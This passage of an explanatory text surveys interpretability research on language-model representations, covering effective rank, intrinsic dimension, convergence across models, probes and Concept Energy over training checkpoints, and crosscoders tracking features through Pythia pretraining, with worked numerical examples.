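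One dimension with a large variance can dominate these numbers. A cloud with 100 independent directions, each with a variance of 1, has an effective rank of 100. Adding one more direction with a variance of 900 lowers the effective rank to 2.2, although the original 100 directions are unchanged. Transformers often have a few coordinates with unusually large values, called outlier dimensions.

One experiment supports Olah's warning that the smaller components may be essential. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) removed the ten leading components from Pythia 1B's activations. The model's accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, barely changed, from 0.838 to 0.849. When they kept only those ten components, accuracy fell to 0.225, about what random guessing among four answers would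 give.

### Intrinsic dimension

Points spread evenly around a circle have an effective rank of 2, but a single number, the angle, locates each one. The intrinsic dimension of a cloud of points is the number of coordinates needed to describe it locally, which is 1 for a circle. The rippled curve from the character-count example lies in five dimensions and has an effective rank of 4, but its intrinsic dimension is also 1.

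Researchers estimate the intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring points. In a cloud of dimension *d*, the number of points within a distance *r* of a given point grows as r^d. Doubling the number of neighbours therefore means going 2 times as far on a line, 1.41 times as far on a plane, and 1.07 times as far in ten dimensions. The estimator finds the *d* that best fits the observed ratios of distances. Very close neighbours mostly reflect noise, and distant ones reflect the cloud's curvature, so the estimate is meaningful only over a range of distances where it is stable.

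In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) measured the intrinsic dimension of activations at the last token of 20-token passages. The five models they used had 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, but the intrinsic dimension was only in the tens. In every model, it rose to a peak and then fell across the layers. The peak began around layer 6 or 7 in four of the models and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, an older model from Meta, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. A second, usually smaller peak came near the final layer.

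The peak depends on training and on meaningful text. Untrained models had no peak, and when Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words, the dimension stayed low in every layer. In Pythia 6.9B, the dimension grew and the peak became sharper as training progressed.

Cheng and colleagues think the peak marks the point where the model completes its first full analysis of the text. Around the peak, probes got worse at identifying the sentence's length and the particular words in it, while probes that detect swapped words and words that don't fit the sentence reached roughly their best accuracy. The peak layers of different models also largely matched in which passages were neighbours.

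The probes for grammar and meaning stayed accurate in later layers, where the dimension was lower, so a high dimension isn't necessary to hold that information. Models whose peak began earlier tended to predict the next token better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the peak's onset and the prediction error. But the 15 data points came from only five models, each tested on three collections of text, so this is weaker evidence than the reported p-value of 0.01 suggests. Earlier work by Valeriani and colleagues, which averaged over tokens, had linked meaning to the dip in dimension after the peak instead.

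Some support comes from neuroscience. Antonello and Cheng (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, found a correlation of 0.85 between a layer's intrinsic dimension and how well its activations predicted brain activity. The peak in intrinsic dimension moved between layers during training before settling at the layers that best predicted brain activity.

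Effective rank doesn't always change across layers in the same way. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) pooled 16 million tokens and found that effective rank rose through the early layers of eight Qwen and OLMo models, peaked, and then levelled off. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) used responses to question-answering tasks and found that effective rank fell to a minimum inside the network and then rose again. A layer profile is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure and which activations produced it.

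### Collapse, expansion and compression during pretraining

Li, Agrawal and colleagues tracked the effective rank during training in Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and in the 1-billion and 7-billion versions of OLMo 2, an open model trained on about 4 trillion tokens. To measure it, they ran 15,000 web texts through each checkpoint and took the last token's activation at the last layer. The training loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank fell, rose and fell again.

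| Phase | Effective rank | Match with word-sequence counts | Answers to questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | Collapses | Low | Text from an early OLMo 2 checkpoint is repetitive |
| "Entropy-seeking" | Grows two- to threefold | Rises and peaks near the end | SciQ accuracy improves |
| "Compression-seeking" | Falls | Levels off or drops slightly | SciQ keeps improving, and most of the gain on TriviaQA comes here |

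The third column shows memorisation, measured as the rank correlation between the language model's probabilities and those of a simple counting model. For each token in an answer, the counting model finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training data, and predicts whatever followed it there. About 72% of the matching runs were at most four tokens long, so the correlation mostly measures knowledge of short phrases. TriviaQA, by contrast, tests knowledge of facts without offering a choice of answers.

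*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) places the collapse in the first 128 training steps of Pythia 160M, 410M and 2.8B. This is less than 0.1% of training and well before the turning point near step 1,000 that studies of individual features report. The late compression can be mild. In the 2.8B model, the effective rank on text from the Pile fell 7%, from 520 to 484, between steps 100,000 and 143,000. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) found a similar drop, recovery and late fall in a related measure for Pythia 1.4B, and put a boundary between two phases of training at 256 to 512 steps.

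*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) tracked how much variance lies between different tokens and how much comes from repeated uses of the same token. In a preregistered test on OLMo 2, the share from repeated uses of the same token fell from 0.988 at initialisation to 0.725, then rose to 0.803. An earlier version of the study's code had silently loaded the finished Pythia 2.8B eight times instead of eight different checkpoints, and the error was noticed only because the curve was suspiciously flat.

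Across checkpoints of the Pythia models, SciQ accuracy and effective rank had correlations between −0.64 and −0.89. This doesn't show that compression improves accuracy, because any two quantities that change steadily late in training will correlate. SciQ accuracy also improved during the expansion phase, so the size and even the sign of the correlation depend on how many checkpoints come from each phase. Li, Agrawal and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational.

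They also reproduced the three phases in a tiny linear model. The model first separated the common classes, then spread out as its predictions for them became more confident. When it finally learned the rare classes, it reused the directions that were already large, and the effective rank fell. The compression disappeared when all classes were equally common, or when the model had about as many dimensions as classes. Neither is true of language models, because some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions. That makes the explanation plausible, though a linear model has no attention or context.

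Later training changes the effective rank again. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it rose during training on example answers and on human preferences, then fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. After reinforcement learning, the model did better on competition mathematics with 16 attempts per problem but worse with 256, which suggests that its answers had become less varied.

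### The same spectrum with different contents

A spectrum gives the size of each direction but not what it encodes. Suppose a second model arranges *man*, *woman*, *king* and *queen* with gender as the long axis and royalty as the short one. The shares are still 80% and 20%, and the effective rank is still 1.65, but the nearest neighbour of *man* is now *king* instead of *woman*. Even randomly shuffling the activations among all the texts would leave the spectrum and the intrinsic dimension unchanged, although the activations would no longer match their texts.

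Effective rank and the share of variance that carries particular information can also move in opposite directions in trained models. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) gave language models sequences generated by an artificial process with hidden states, and measured how much of the variance in their representations carried one kind of information about those states. During reinforcement learning, the effective rank fell in every run. That share of variance rose in some runs and fell in those where the training objective kept the model's predictions close to its original ones.

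Distances within the cloud also predict the model's behavior poorly. *Lexical Reference Frames* (2026) replaced the activation at one position with one from another position in the same layer and measured how much the output changed, using 7,961 pairs per layer in each of two models, SmolLM3 3B and OLMo 3 7B. No distance within the cloud had a rank correlation above 0.28 with the change in output. Distance along the cloud's curved surface did worse than the ordinary cosine, with correlations below 0.1. A comparison based on how the remaining layers respond to each activation reached correlations of 0.94 and 0.95.

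### Comparing two models

To compare two models, researchers give both the same inputs, subtract each model's average activation, and compute a Gram matrix for each. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the cosine between the two matrices, treated as long lists of numbers. The models can have different numbers of dimensions. CKA is 0.47 for the two arrangements of the four words. Representational similarity analysis is a similar method that correlates tables of distances.

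Outlier dimensions can dominate CKA too. Suppose two models each have 100 dimensions with a variance of 1 that are unrelated to the other model's, plus one shared dimension with a variance of 900. With enough inputs, their CKA is 0.9999.

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, used CKA to compare 23 models from six families, with 0.4 to 32 billion parameters. They treated a word's activations in 100 Wikipedia passages as a cloud of points representing a concept. For most pairs of models, CKA was above 0.7 at matching relative depths, both for the arrangement of points within a cloud and for the arrangement of different words in the same prompt. Scrambling the prompts or replacing one model with static word embeddings lowered the agreement, so simple word statistics shared by the models don't fully explain it.

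They also studied how context moves concepts. For about 1,000 words, they subtracted a word's activation in a neutral prompt from its activation in a prompt about, for example, the feelings it evokes. This gave an arrow for each word, and together the arrows form a displacement field. At the layers they examined, the arrows typically pointed 38 to 50 degrees away from their average direction, compared with about 90 degrees for random arrows. A single steering vector for "feelings" would therefore be roughly right for many words but would miss much of context's effect on each one. Abstract words deviated more from the average direction than concrete ones, though the correlations were modest, at −0.21 to −0.41.

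Hu and colleagues then tested whether one model's arrows could help predict another's. If "fork" moves much as "spoon" and "knife" do in Qwen, averaging Llama's arrows for "spoon" and "knife" can predict its arrow for "fork". These predictions were better than those made with random weights in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. The models therefore share a pattern of which words move alike, though the directions themselves can differ.

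Different models also seem to represent the differences between concepts in similar ways. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) rotated one model's space to fit another's and compared the vectors between concepts, such as the one from "cat" to "dog". The average cosine similarity was 0.91 between language models and 0.49 between vision and language models. It was near zero for untrained networks, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the match.

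### Do representations converge as models improve?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their architecture or type of data. Their main evidence came from comparing which image–caption pairs lie close together in each model's representations. Better language models shared more of these neighbours with vision models.

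Hu and colleagues' results fit this claim. A model's agreement with the displacement field of Qwen2.5 32B had a correlation of 0.78 with its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but only 0.31 with its size. However, five of the 16 models belong to the same family as Qwen2.5 32B. Language models also learn from similar text, so comparisons with vision models are a harder test.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that much of the apparent convergence comes from larger models being wider and deeper. For two unrelated random clouds of *n* points in *d* dimensions, ordinary CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 points, it rises from about 0.2 at 256 dimensions to 0.8 at 4,096. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 40-layer models have 1,600, so the deeper models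 have more chances to match by luck.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which image went with which caption and repeating the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. They then rescaled the raw scores so that the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores became zero and perfect agreement stayed at one. If that percentile is 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the overlap between each input's ten nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on overall geometry, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

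The correction may have removed a real trend. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the chance level of a best-layer score depends on the models' effective dimension, which can change with model size. For the first LLaMA models, correcting the best-layer CKA changed its trend with size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared models at a fixed layer, halfway through or at the end, the trend kept its sign after correction. It is therefore still unclear whether overall geometry converges.

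In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke and colleagues (2026) found that neighbour overlap declines on larger sets of images and captions, and concluded that models share only coarse meaning. Shi, Han and colleagues reply that the test becomes stricter as the set grows, because the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 inputs but the closest 0.001% of a million. When they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the number of inputs, the overlap was close to stable. This answers part of the objection, but it also means that the models agree more on broad neighbourhoods than on fine distinctions.

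Models can also represent the input similarly but diverge later in their processing. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models before and after the answer was determined, and found a CKA of 0.875 before and 0.274 after. Even a high CKA throughout the network wouldn't show which features the models share. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could converge on a distinction that people have no concept for.

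## Following labelled concepts through training

A probe trained on a finished model can show that the model encodes a concept, but not when it began to. To find out, researchers train a new probe at each checkpoint, using the same labelled examples, and plot each probe's score on held-out examples against the training step.

One way to date the concept's arrival from the plot is to find the interval where the score rises fastest and take its midpoint. Suppose a probe's selectivity is 0.10 at step 256, 0.20 at step 512 and 0.25 at step 1,000. Selectivity rises fastest per doubling of the step count between steps 256 and 512, and the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is √(256 × 512) ≈ 362. The true date could be anywhere in that interval.

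### Grammar first, then knowledge

*Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) reviews the early studies. In 2019, Naomi Saphra and Adam Lopez found that a pre-transformer language model encoded parts of speech before it encoded topics. In 2020 and 2021, two other teams studied ALBERT and RoBERTa, transformers that learn by filling in missing words. In both models, probes for syntax improved sooner than probes for world knowledge or reasoning.

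Müller-Eberstein and colleagues then tested nine tasks on five copies of BERT, another model that fills in missing words, each trained from a different random seed. The earliest public checkpoint after initialisation was at step 20,000, when many scores were already close to their final values, so the team trained its own earlier checkpoints. Most of the improvement came between steps 1,000 and 10,000, within the first 0.5% of training.

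By step 10,000, probes for parts of speech and topics had reached 90% of their final scores. Probes for grammatical dependencies, such as which noun is a verb's subject, took until about step 100,000. Scores for the names of people and organisations kept improving after that, probably because a model has to see many names to recognise them. The linear probe barely beat chance on question answering at any point, so we can infer little about reasoning from this order.

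The same study measured how far the subspace spanned by each probe's weights turned between checkpoints. The angle between two subspaces is 0° if they coincide and 90° if they are perpendicular. During the steep phase, the subspaces turned by about 45° from one checkpoint to the next. They were still turning by 5–20° at the end of training, long after most scores had levelled off.

### A new probe may read a different signal

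A probe can rotate during training even if the model's own direction for the concept stays still. In the earlier example of French and English texts, the probe pointed 43 degrees away from the language axis when the language signal was noisy and 2 degrees away when the signal was clean. If training removes that noise, the probe turns 41 degrees while the language axis stays fixed.

The score has the same problem. An early probe for nouns might rely on the word itself and a later one on its context, but the plot would join their scores into one smooth curve. Researchers could also apply the unchanged old probe to the new checkpoint. The old signal is still there if the probe works, but if it fails, the signal may have been lost or only moved.

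### From single words to longer phrases

Researchers can also follow a model's predictions, which doesn't require a probe. An n-gram model predicts each token from the n − 1 tokens before it, based on how often each token followed them in a body of text. A unigram model (n = 1) uses only how common each token is, and a bigram model (n = 2) uses the preceding token.

*Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), by Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen, showed that four language models' predictions first approached the unigram distribution and then moved away from it. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023), by Chang, Tu and Bergen, extended the comparison to five-token sequences, using five transformers with 124 million parameters. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens these models generated were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of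 their completions contained the phrase "of the first". The similarity between their predictions and the unigram model's peaked at around step 1,000. Similarity to the 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models peaked later, in that order.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) found the same progression in Pythia models, which are transformers, and in two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV. A model whose output matches bigram predictions doesn't necessarily store a table of bigrams, and it may already encode other things that have little effect on its output.

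Step numbers from different studies are not comparable because batch sizes differ. A thousand steps cover about 33 million tokens in the models Chang and colleagues trained and about 2.1 billion in Pythia.

### Measuring which directions matter to the loss

Even a perfect probe wouldn't show whether a concept matters to the training objective at a given point in training. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) measure this by combining probes with the gradients of the next-token loss. Their measure has four parts.

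The first is the concept subspace, *U*, which they take from the weights of a linear probe. A probe for a quantity gives one direction, while a probe that sorts tokens into *C* classes gives *C* − 1, because only the differences between the classes' weight vectors affect its prediction. The probe for 16 parts of speech therefore gives 15 directions in Pythia-410M's 1,024-dimensional space.

The second is the average gradient outer product. At each token position, the gradient *g* is a vector that describes how the next-token loss would change if the activation moved slightly in any direction. The average gradient outer product is the matrix

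G = average of g gᵀ

For a unit vector *u*, uᵀGu is the average of (g·u)². It measures how sensitive the loss is to movement along *u*, much as a covariance matrix measures how much the activations vary along *u*.

The third is Optimization Engagement. The share of the total squared gradient that lies in the concept subspace is

π = trace(UᵀGU) / trace(G)

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A random subspace with *k* of the *d* dimensions would capture k/d on average, so Wang and colleagues define

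Optimization Engagement = log₂(π / (k/d))

A value of 0 means the concept's subspace captures no more than a random subspace would on average, and each additional unit means it captures twice as much.

The fourth is Concept Energy, which uses a control task to correct for memorised words:

Concept Energy = Optimization Engagement (real task) − Optimization Engagement (control task)

Both probes have the same number of directions, so k/d cancels. Concept Energy is the logarithm of the ratio of the squared gradient in the real subspace to that in the control subspace.

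For example, suppose activations have two dimensions and the gradients at two tokens are (3, 1) and (1, −1). The total squared gradient averages 6 per token.

| Direction | Average squared gradient along it | Share | Optimization Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real probe, (1, 0) | (9 + 1)/2 = 5 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Control probe, (0.6, 0.8) | (6.76 + 0.04)/2 = 3.4 | 0.57 | 0.18 |

The Concept Energy is 0.74 − 0.18 = 0.56, so the real direction captures about 1.5 times as much as the control.

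High Concept Energy means that the loss is sensitive along the concept's directions. Wang and colleagues sometimes describe Concept Energy as pressure from the loss on a concept, but training may not be pushing the activations consistently one way, because squaring the gradients discards their sign. Gradients of (1, 0) at one token and (−1, 0) at another would cancel if averaged, yet both add to *G*.

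### Does the energy peak come first?

The experiment covered 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, from step 1 to step 143,000, roughly doubling each time. The 12 tasks were:

- Five word statistics: how common a token is, how probable it is after the previous one or two tokens, and how much each of those earlier tokens raises or lowers its probability.
- Four syntactic properties: part of speech, the type and length of a word's grammatical link to another word, and its depth in the sentence's tree.
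- Three semantic properties: the type of a named entity, and broad categories of nouns and verbs, such as "location" or "motion".

The gradients came from up to eight positions in each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. The team trained three real and three control probes for every task, layer and checkpoint.

Concept Energy was near zero for most tasks during the first 32 steps. From step 64 on, it was positive in about 90% of the combinations of layer and checkpoint, but its size varied a lot. In Pythia-410M, the median from step 64 on was 1.01 for token frequency, which means the token-frequency subspace captured about twice as much squared gradient as its control. The median was 0.38 for parts of speech (about 30% more than the control) and 0.10 for verb categories (about 7% more).

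The researchers compared two dates for each task: the first clear peak in Concept Energy and the steepest rise in selectivity. They averaged each date over the layers and treated dates less than half a checkpoint interval apart as equal. The energy peak came first in 11 of 12 tasks in Pythia-410M and in 9 of 12 in Pythia-1B. These counts depend heavily on how one dates the energy, as the paper's appendix shows:

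| Date used for Concept Energy | Pythia-410M: earlier / same / later | Pythia-1B: earlier / same / later |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest value | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of the total accumulated | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

Wang and colleagues chose the first peak because their hypothesis is about when the loss first becomes sensitive to a concept. That's reasonable, but it also favours the hypothesis. If a curve has several peaks, some of them noise, the first will tend to come early, whereas the steepest rise can fall anywhere.

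Parts of speech gave the cleanest curves, with exactly one peak in every layer of both models. Their energy peak coincided with the rise in selectivity in Pythia-410M and came slightly after it in Pythia-1B. Noun categories support the hypothesis better, since their curves also mostly had one peak and the energy peak came before the rise in selectivity in both models.

Using the same probe to define the subspace and measure selectivity could also link the two dates artificially. To check, the team trained separate probes on two halves of the data and got nearly the same dates. But they did this only for parts of speech in Pythia-410M, where there was no gap between the dates.

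On two tasks, the length of grammatical links and depth in the tree, the control probes scored higher than the real ones at every checkpoint, so selectivity was negative. Wang and colleagues advise caution about the timing in such cases. Without those two tasks, the energy peak came first in 9 of 10 tasks in Pythia-410M and 8 of 10 in Pythia-1B.

### Repeated peaks

About 45% of the layer curves in each model had more than one peak. In layer 3 of Pythia-1B, Concept Energy for token frequency peaked early, fell, and then rose again to end high. Wang and colleagues suggest that a concept may need continual reinforcement, or that a model may learn it at several points in training.

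Some of the extra peaks are probably noise. The probes for word statistics have only one direction each, so random variation affects them about four times as much as the 15-direction probe for parts of speech. They also had repeated peaks in 57% of layers, compared with 36–38% for the other tasks. But noise wouldn't easily explain the sustained late rise seen across many layers for token frequency.

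### Behaviour comes later

Wang and colleagues compared internal changes with behaviour by studying subject–verb agreement in Pythia-410M. Their probe used the activation just before the verb to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. Every sentence had a misleading noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". They measured behaviour with BLiMP, a test of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail. The model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

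Selectivity rose fastest around step 297, Concept Energy first peaked around step 357, and accuracy on BLiMP rose fastest around step 1,414. The first two events are treated as simultaneous, and both came about two checkpoints before the change in behaviour on BLiMP.

The gap may be smaller than it looks. On the probe's test sentences, the last word before the verb is enough to guess whether the verb is singular or plural with 85% accuracy, and the probe reached 93% only after about 1,000 steps. Some of the early rise could therefore come from cues in the last word, although subtracting the control task removes what the probe could memorise. BLiMP also uses different sentences from the probe, so its items may be harder for other reasons.

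The team also compared the models' predictions with unigram, bigram and trigram statistics. In both models, the energy peaked before the predictions came closest to each of the three. Pythia-410M was closest to the unigram distribution at step 256 and Pythia-1B at step 128. The predictions then moved away from it, but probes could still read how common a token was just as well as before. The models evidently kept this information but relied on it less exclusively.

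### What the order says about cause

If an internal change is complete before a behaviour begins, the behaviour can't have caused it. But this order doesn't show that the internal change caused the behaviour, since a third change could have caused both. The dates mark the peaks or steepest points of overlapping curves, so one process may begin before the other ends.

Two measures of the same process can change fastest at different times. A test that requires several correct steps in a row will improve later than a probe for one of those steps. Small networks trained on arithmetic also change gradually inside before their test scores jump.

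Intervening on the model at each checkpoint gives stronger evidence. Sean Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes an experiment of this kind on ambiguous words such as "lamb", which has different meanings in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In Pythia-14M, certain attention heads began to attend from the ambiguous word to the disambiguating one at about the time the model began to separate the two meanings. The timing alone didn't show that the heads contributed to the separation, so Trott and a colleague ablated them at every checkpoint. Ablation had no effect early in training, but later it impaired the model more than ablating random heads did. The damage was smaller in larger models, apparently because several heads do the same job.

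Wang and colleagues made no such intervention, and they warn against citing Concept Energy as evidence that a model uses a concept. They also note that a probe's subspace can include properties that only correlate with the label, and can miss concepts that aren't encoded linearly. One could test whether sensitivity to the loss helps create a concept by retraining the model with the part of the gradient in the concept's subspace removed, and checking whether the concept still forms. Their two models belong to one family and saw the data in the same order, so it is unclear how general the timing is.

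### Stages in the loss landscape

Researchers can use the local learning coefficient to look for stages of training without choosing any concepts. Consider the region of weight settings around the current one where the loss rises by less than ε. If the volume of this region shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε approaches zero, then λ is the coefficient.

With a single weight *w* and a loss of w², the loss stays below ε when *w* is between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the limits are −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. The w⁴ loss is flatter near its minimum and has a lower coefficient.

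Jesse Hoogland and colleagues used this coefficient to identify stages in a transformer's development, and George Wang and colleagues later refined it to follow individual parts of the model, such as attention heads. The coefficient describes the model's weights, whereas Concept Energy describes its activations. The coefficient can therefore reveal a stage that nobody anticipated, but finding out what the model learned in that stage takes further work. Concept Energy is measured for a named concept, but it could miss the stage altogether. Measuring both on the same checkpoints would show whether energy peaks cluster at the boundaries between stages.

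### The axis, spread and length of a concept

Another method avoids training probes. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, collect activations for examples of a concept and enclose them in a simple shape, which they call a capsule. It has three properties:

- The axis is the average direction of the activations, after each has been scaled to length one.
- The span is the largest cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between any activation and the axis.
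- The norm band runs from the shortest activation to the longest.

For the activations (4, 3), (4, −3) and (10, 0), the axis is (1, 0), the span is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the norm band runs from 5 to 10. Fitting a new capsule at each checkpoint shows whether the concept's activations have rotated, spread out or changed in length.

Capsules describe concepts only loosely. For the mathematical concepts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, they contained 93% of held-out examples on average, but the reported separation score implies that they also contained roughly 60% of examples without the concept. The span and norm band depend on the most extreme examples, so one unusual activation can change them.

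Only one of the paper's three training studies concerns a text-only language model. Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B by reinforcement learning on 500 school mathematics problems, which raised its accuracy on held-out problems from 51.2% to 53.6%. They followed 18 concepts, including arithmetic operations and units of measurement, at five layers. Most capsules barely changed. The clearest exception was "minute" at layer 27, where the span fell from 0.711 to 0.594, so the widest angle from the axis narrowed from 73 to 66 degrees. This case was picked from 90 combinations of concept and layer, so it needs replication before it is given much weight.

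The second study used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-VL, a language model combined with an image encoder, to answer questions about pictures. The concepts were visual, and their axes moved almost only in the final layer, by about 13 degrees.

The third study followed the pretraining of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions rather than generate text. Axes rotated at every layer the team examined, and the span shrank from 0.61 to 0.28 in the last one. The comparison started at epoch 10 because the untrained network had no meaningful axes, so even this study describes how concepts changed after they formed.

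### Only concepts with labels

Capsules and probes both need someone to choose the concepts first. In these studies, the parts of speech came from annotated sentences and the mathematical concepts came from hand-picked groups of words. If a model begins to sort words by a distinction that isn't on the list, the curves for the listed concepts may stay flat, or rise a little because those concepts correlate with the new distinction. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence that no new concept is forming.

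## Following discovered features through training

Probes from different checkpoints are easy to match because each is trained for a labeled concept. SAE latents have no labels, so if researchers train one SAE on activations from step 1,000 and another on activations from step 2,000, latent 17 in the first has no connection with latent 17 in the second. Even two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint learn partly different latents if their random seeds differ.

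Matching latents by direction can pair latents that represent different features. Suppose a model encodes plural subjects along (1, 0) at step 1,000 and along (0, 1) at step 2,000, by which time (1, 0) encodes the past tense. Matching by direction would pair the old plural latent with the new past-tense latent. Matching latents that are active on the same tokens would correctly pair the two plural latents, but it would fail for a feature that kept its direction and became active on different tokens. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance what makes two latents the same feature.

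### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A crosscoder, a design that Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns a single dictionary for all the checkpoints. Researchers run the same text through every checkpoint, so each token comes with one activation per checkpoint. The encoder combines these activations into one list of latents:

z = σ(E₁h₁ + E₂h₂ + … + b)

Here hₜ is the activation at checkpoint *t*, Eₜ is that checkpoint's encoder matrix, and σ is a function such as ReLU that sets weak values to zero. Each checkpoint has its own decoder, which rebuilds its activation from the shared list:

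ĥₜ = z₁d₁(t) + z₂d₂(t) + … + cₜ

A latent therefore has the same activity at every checkpoint, but its decoder direction can turn, grow or shrink. Training minimises

loss = Σₜ ‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ Ω(zᵢ‖dᵢ(t)‖)

where Ω is an increasing function. If Ω(u) = u, the second term is an L1 penalty.

An ordinary SAE usually fixes the length of its decoder directions at one, but a crosscoder lets the lengths vary, and researchers read the decoder norm, the length of dᵢ(t), as the feature's strength at checkpoint *t*. Suppose a model doesn't encode plural subjects at step 0 and later encodes them as (0, 3). For a latent with an activity of 1, the best decoder vector at step 0 is zero, because any other vector would increase both the error and the penalty. At the later checkpoint, the best vector is close to (0, 3). Researchers usually divide each latent's norms by their maximum, since doubling a latent's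 activity and halving all its decoder vectors would leave the error and penalty unchanged.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested this reading with probes. For each latent and checkpoint, they trained a probe to predict from that checkpoint's activations whether the latent was active. The probe's error was lower where the decoder norm was larger, with an average correlation of −0.87. The norm seems to track how easily the latent's activity can be read from a checkpoint. But the labels for these probes came from the crosscoder, so the test can't show that the crosscoder's latents match the model's features.

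### When a shared feature looks unique

The sparsity penalty can distort the decoder norms. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied crosscoders for a base model and its chat-tuned version, and found that an L1 penalty can make a feature that both models share look unique to one of them. The same error can occur when a crosscoder compares two checkpoints.

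One cause is that the penalty shrinks the decoder vectors of weak features to zero. Suppose a feature has a strength of 0.4 at an early checkpoint, the latent's activity is 1, and λ is 1. A decoder vector of length 0.4 gives no error and a penalty of 0.4. A zero vector gives a squared error of 0.16 and no penalty. The zero vector has the lower total loss, so the crosscoder records the feature as absent.

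The penalty also doesn't favor keeping a feature in one latent. Suppose a feature's vector is (2, 0) at one checkpoint and (0, 3) at the next. A shared latent with an activity of 1 has a penalty of 2 + 3 = 5. Two separate latents with the same activity, each with a zero vector at the other's checkpoint, have penalties of 2 and 3, also 5 in total. With two latents, it looks as if one feature disappeared and another appeared.

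Minder and colleagues' remedy, the BatchTopK crosscoder, replaces the L1 penalty with a limit on the number of latent activations kept in each batch of tokens. It multiplies each activation by the sum of the latent's decoder norms and keeps those with the largest products. Splitting a feature into two latents uses up two of the kept activations instead of one, so training favours a single shared latent.

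### Before and after step 1,000

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on 32 Pythia checkpoints, 20 of them from before step 10,000. The crosscoders had up to 98,304 latents for layer 6 of Pythia-160M and 32,768 for layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B, and each was trained on 800 million tokens. At each Pythia-160M checkpoint, the crosscoder reconstructed the activations about as well as an SAE trained on that checkpoint alone.

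Most latents followed one of two courses. Some were present at step 0, and their norms dropped suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then slowly declined. These latents respond to particular tokens, which even a random network can distinguish. Others, the emergent latents, had norms near zero until about step 1,000 and peaked at very different times, some rising abruptly and some gradually. The figure of step 1,000 is approximate because the neighbouring checkpoints are at steps 512 and 2,000.

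Once formed, most emergent latents stayed above a threshold for more than 60% of the checkpoints. This is close to the most one could expect, because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come before step 1,000. A latent that appeared at step 1,000 and never faded would be above the threshold for 66% of the checkpoints.

Ge and colleagues also report that most latents turned sharply around step 1,000, so that their directions before and after it are nearly perpendicular. This is weaker evidence of a turn than it sounds, because the measurement covers emergent latents, whose decoder vectors are close to zero before step 1,000. The direction of such a short vector may be mostly noise, and a random direction in 768 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to almost any other. Latents with long decoder vectors both before and after step 1,000 would give a better test.

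After step 1,000 the directions turned more slowly and stayed noticeably similar to how they were just after the turn. Some of this similarity may come from the crosscoder, because its training started with identical decoders for all the checkpoints.

### Simple features and complex ones

In the Pythia-6.9B crosscoder, Ge and colleagues used simple rules to pick out three kinds of latent:

| Kind | When it is active | Latents found | Main period of growth |
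|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | After a particular token, whatever the current token is | 230 | Steps 1,000–5,000 |
| Induction | When a token recurs whose earlier continuation is likely to follow again, such as the second "Harry" in a text that mentions "Harry Potter" | 827 | Steps 10,000–100,000 |
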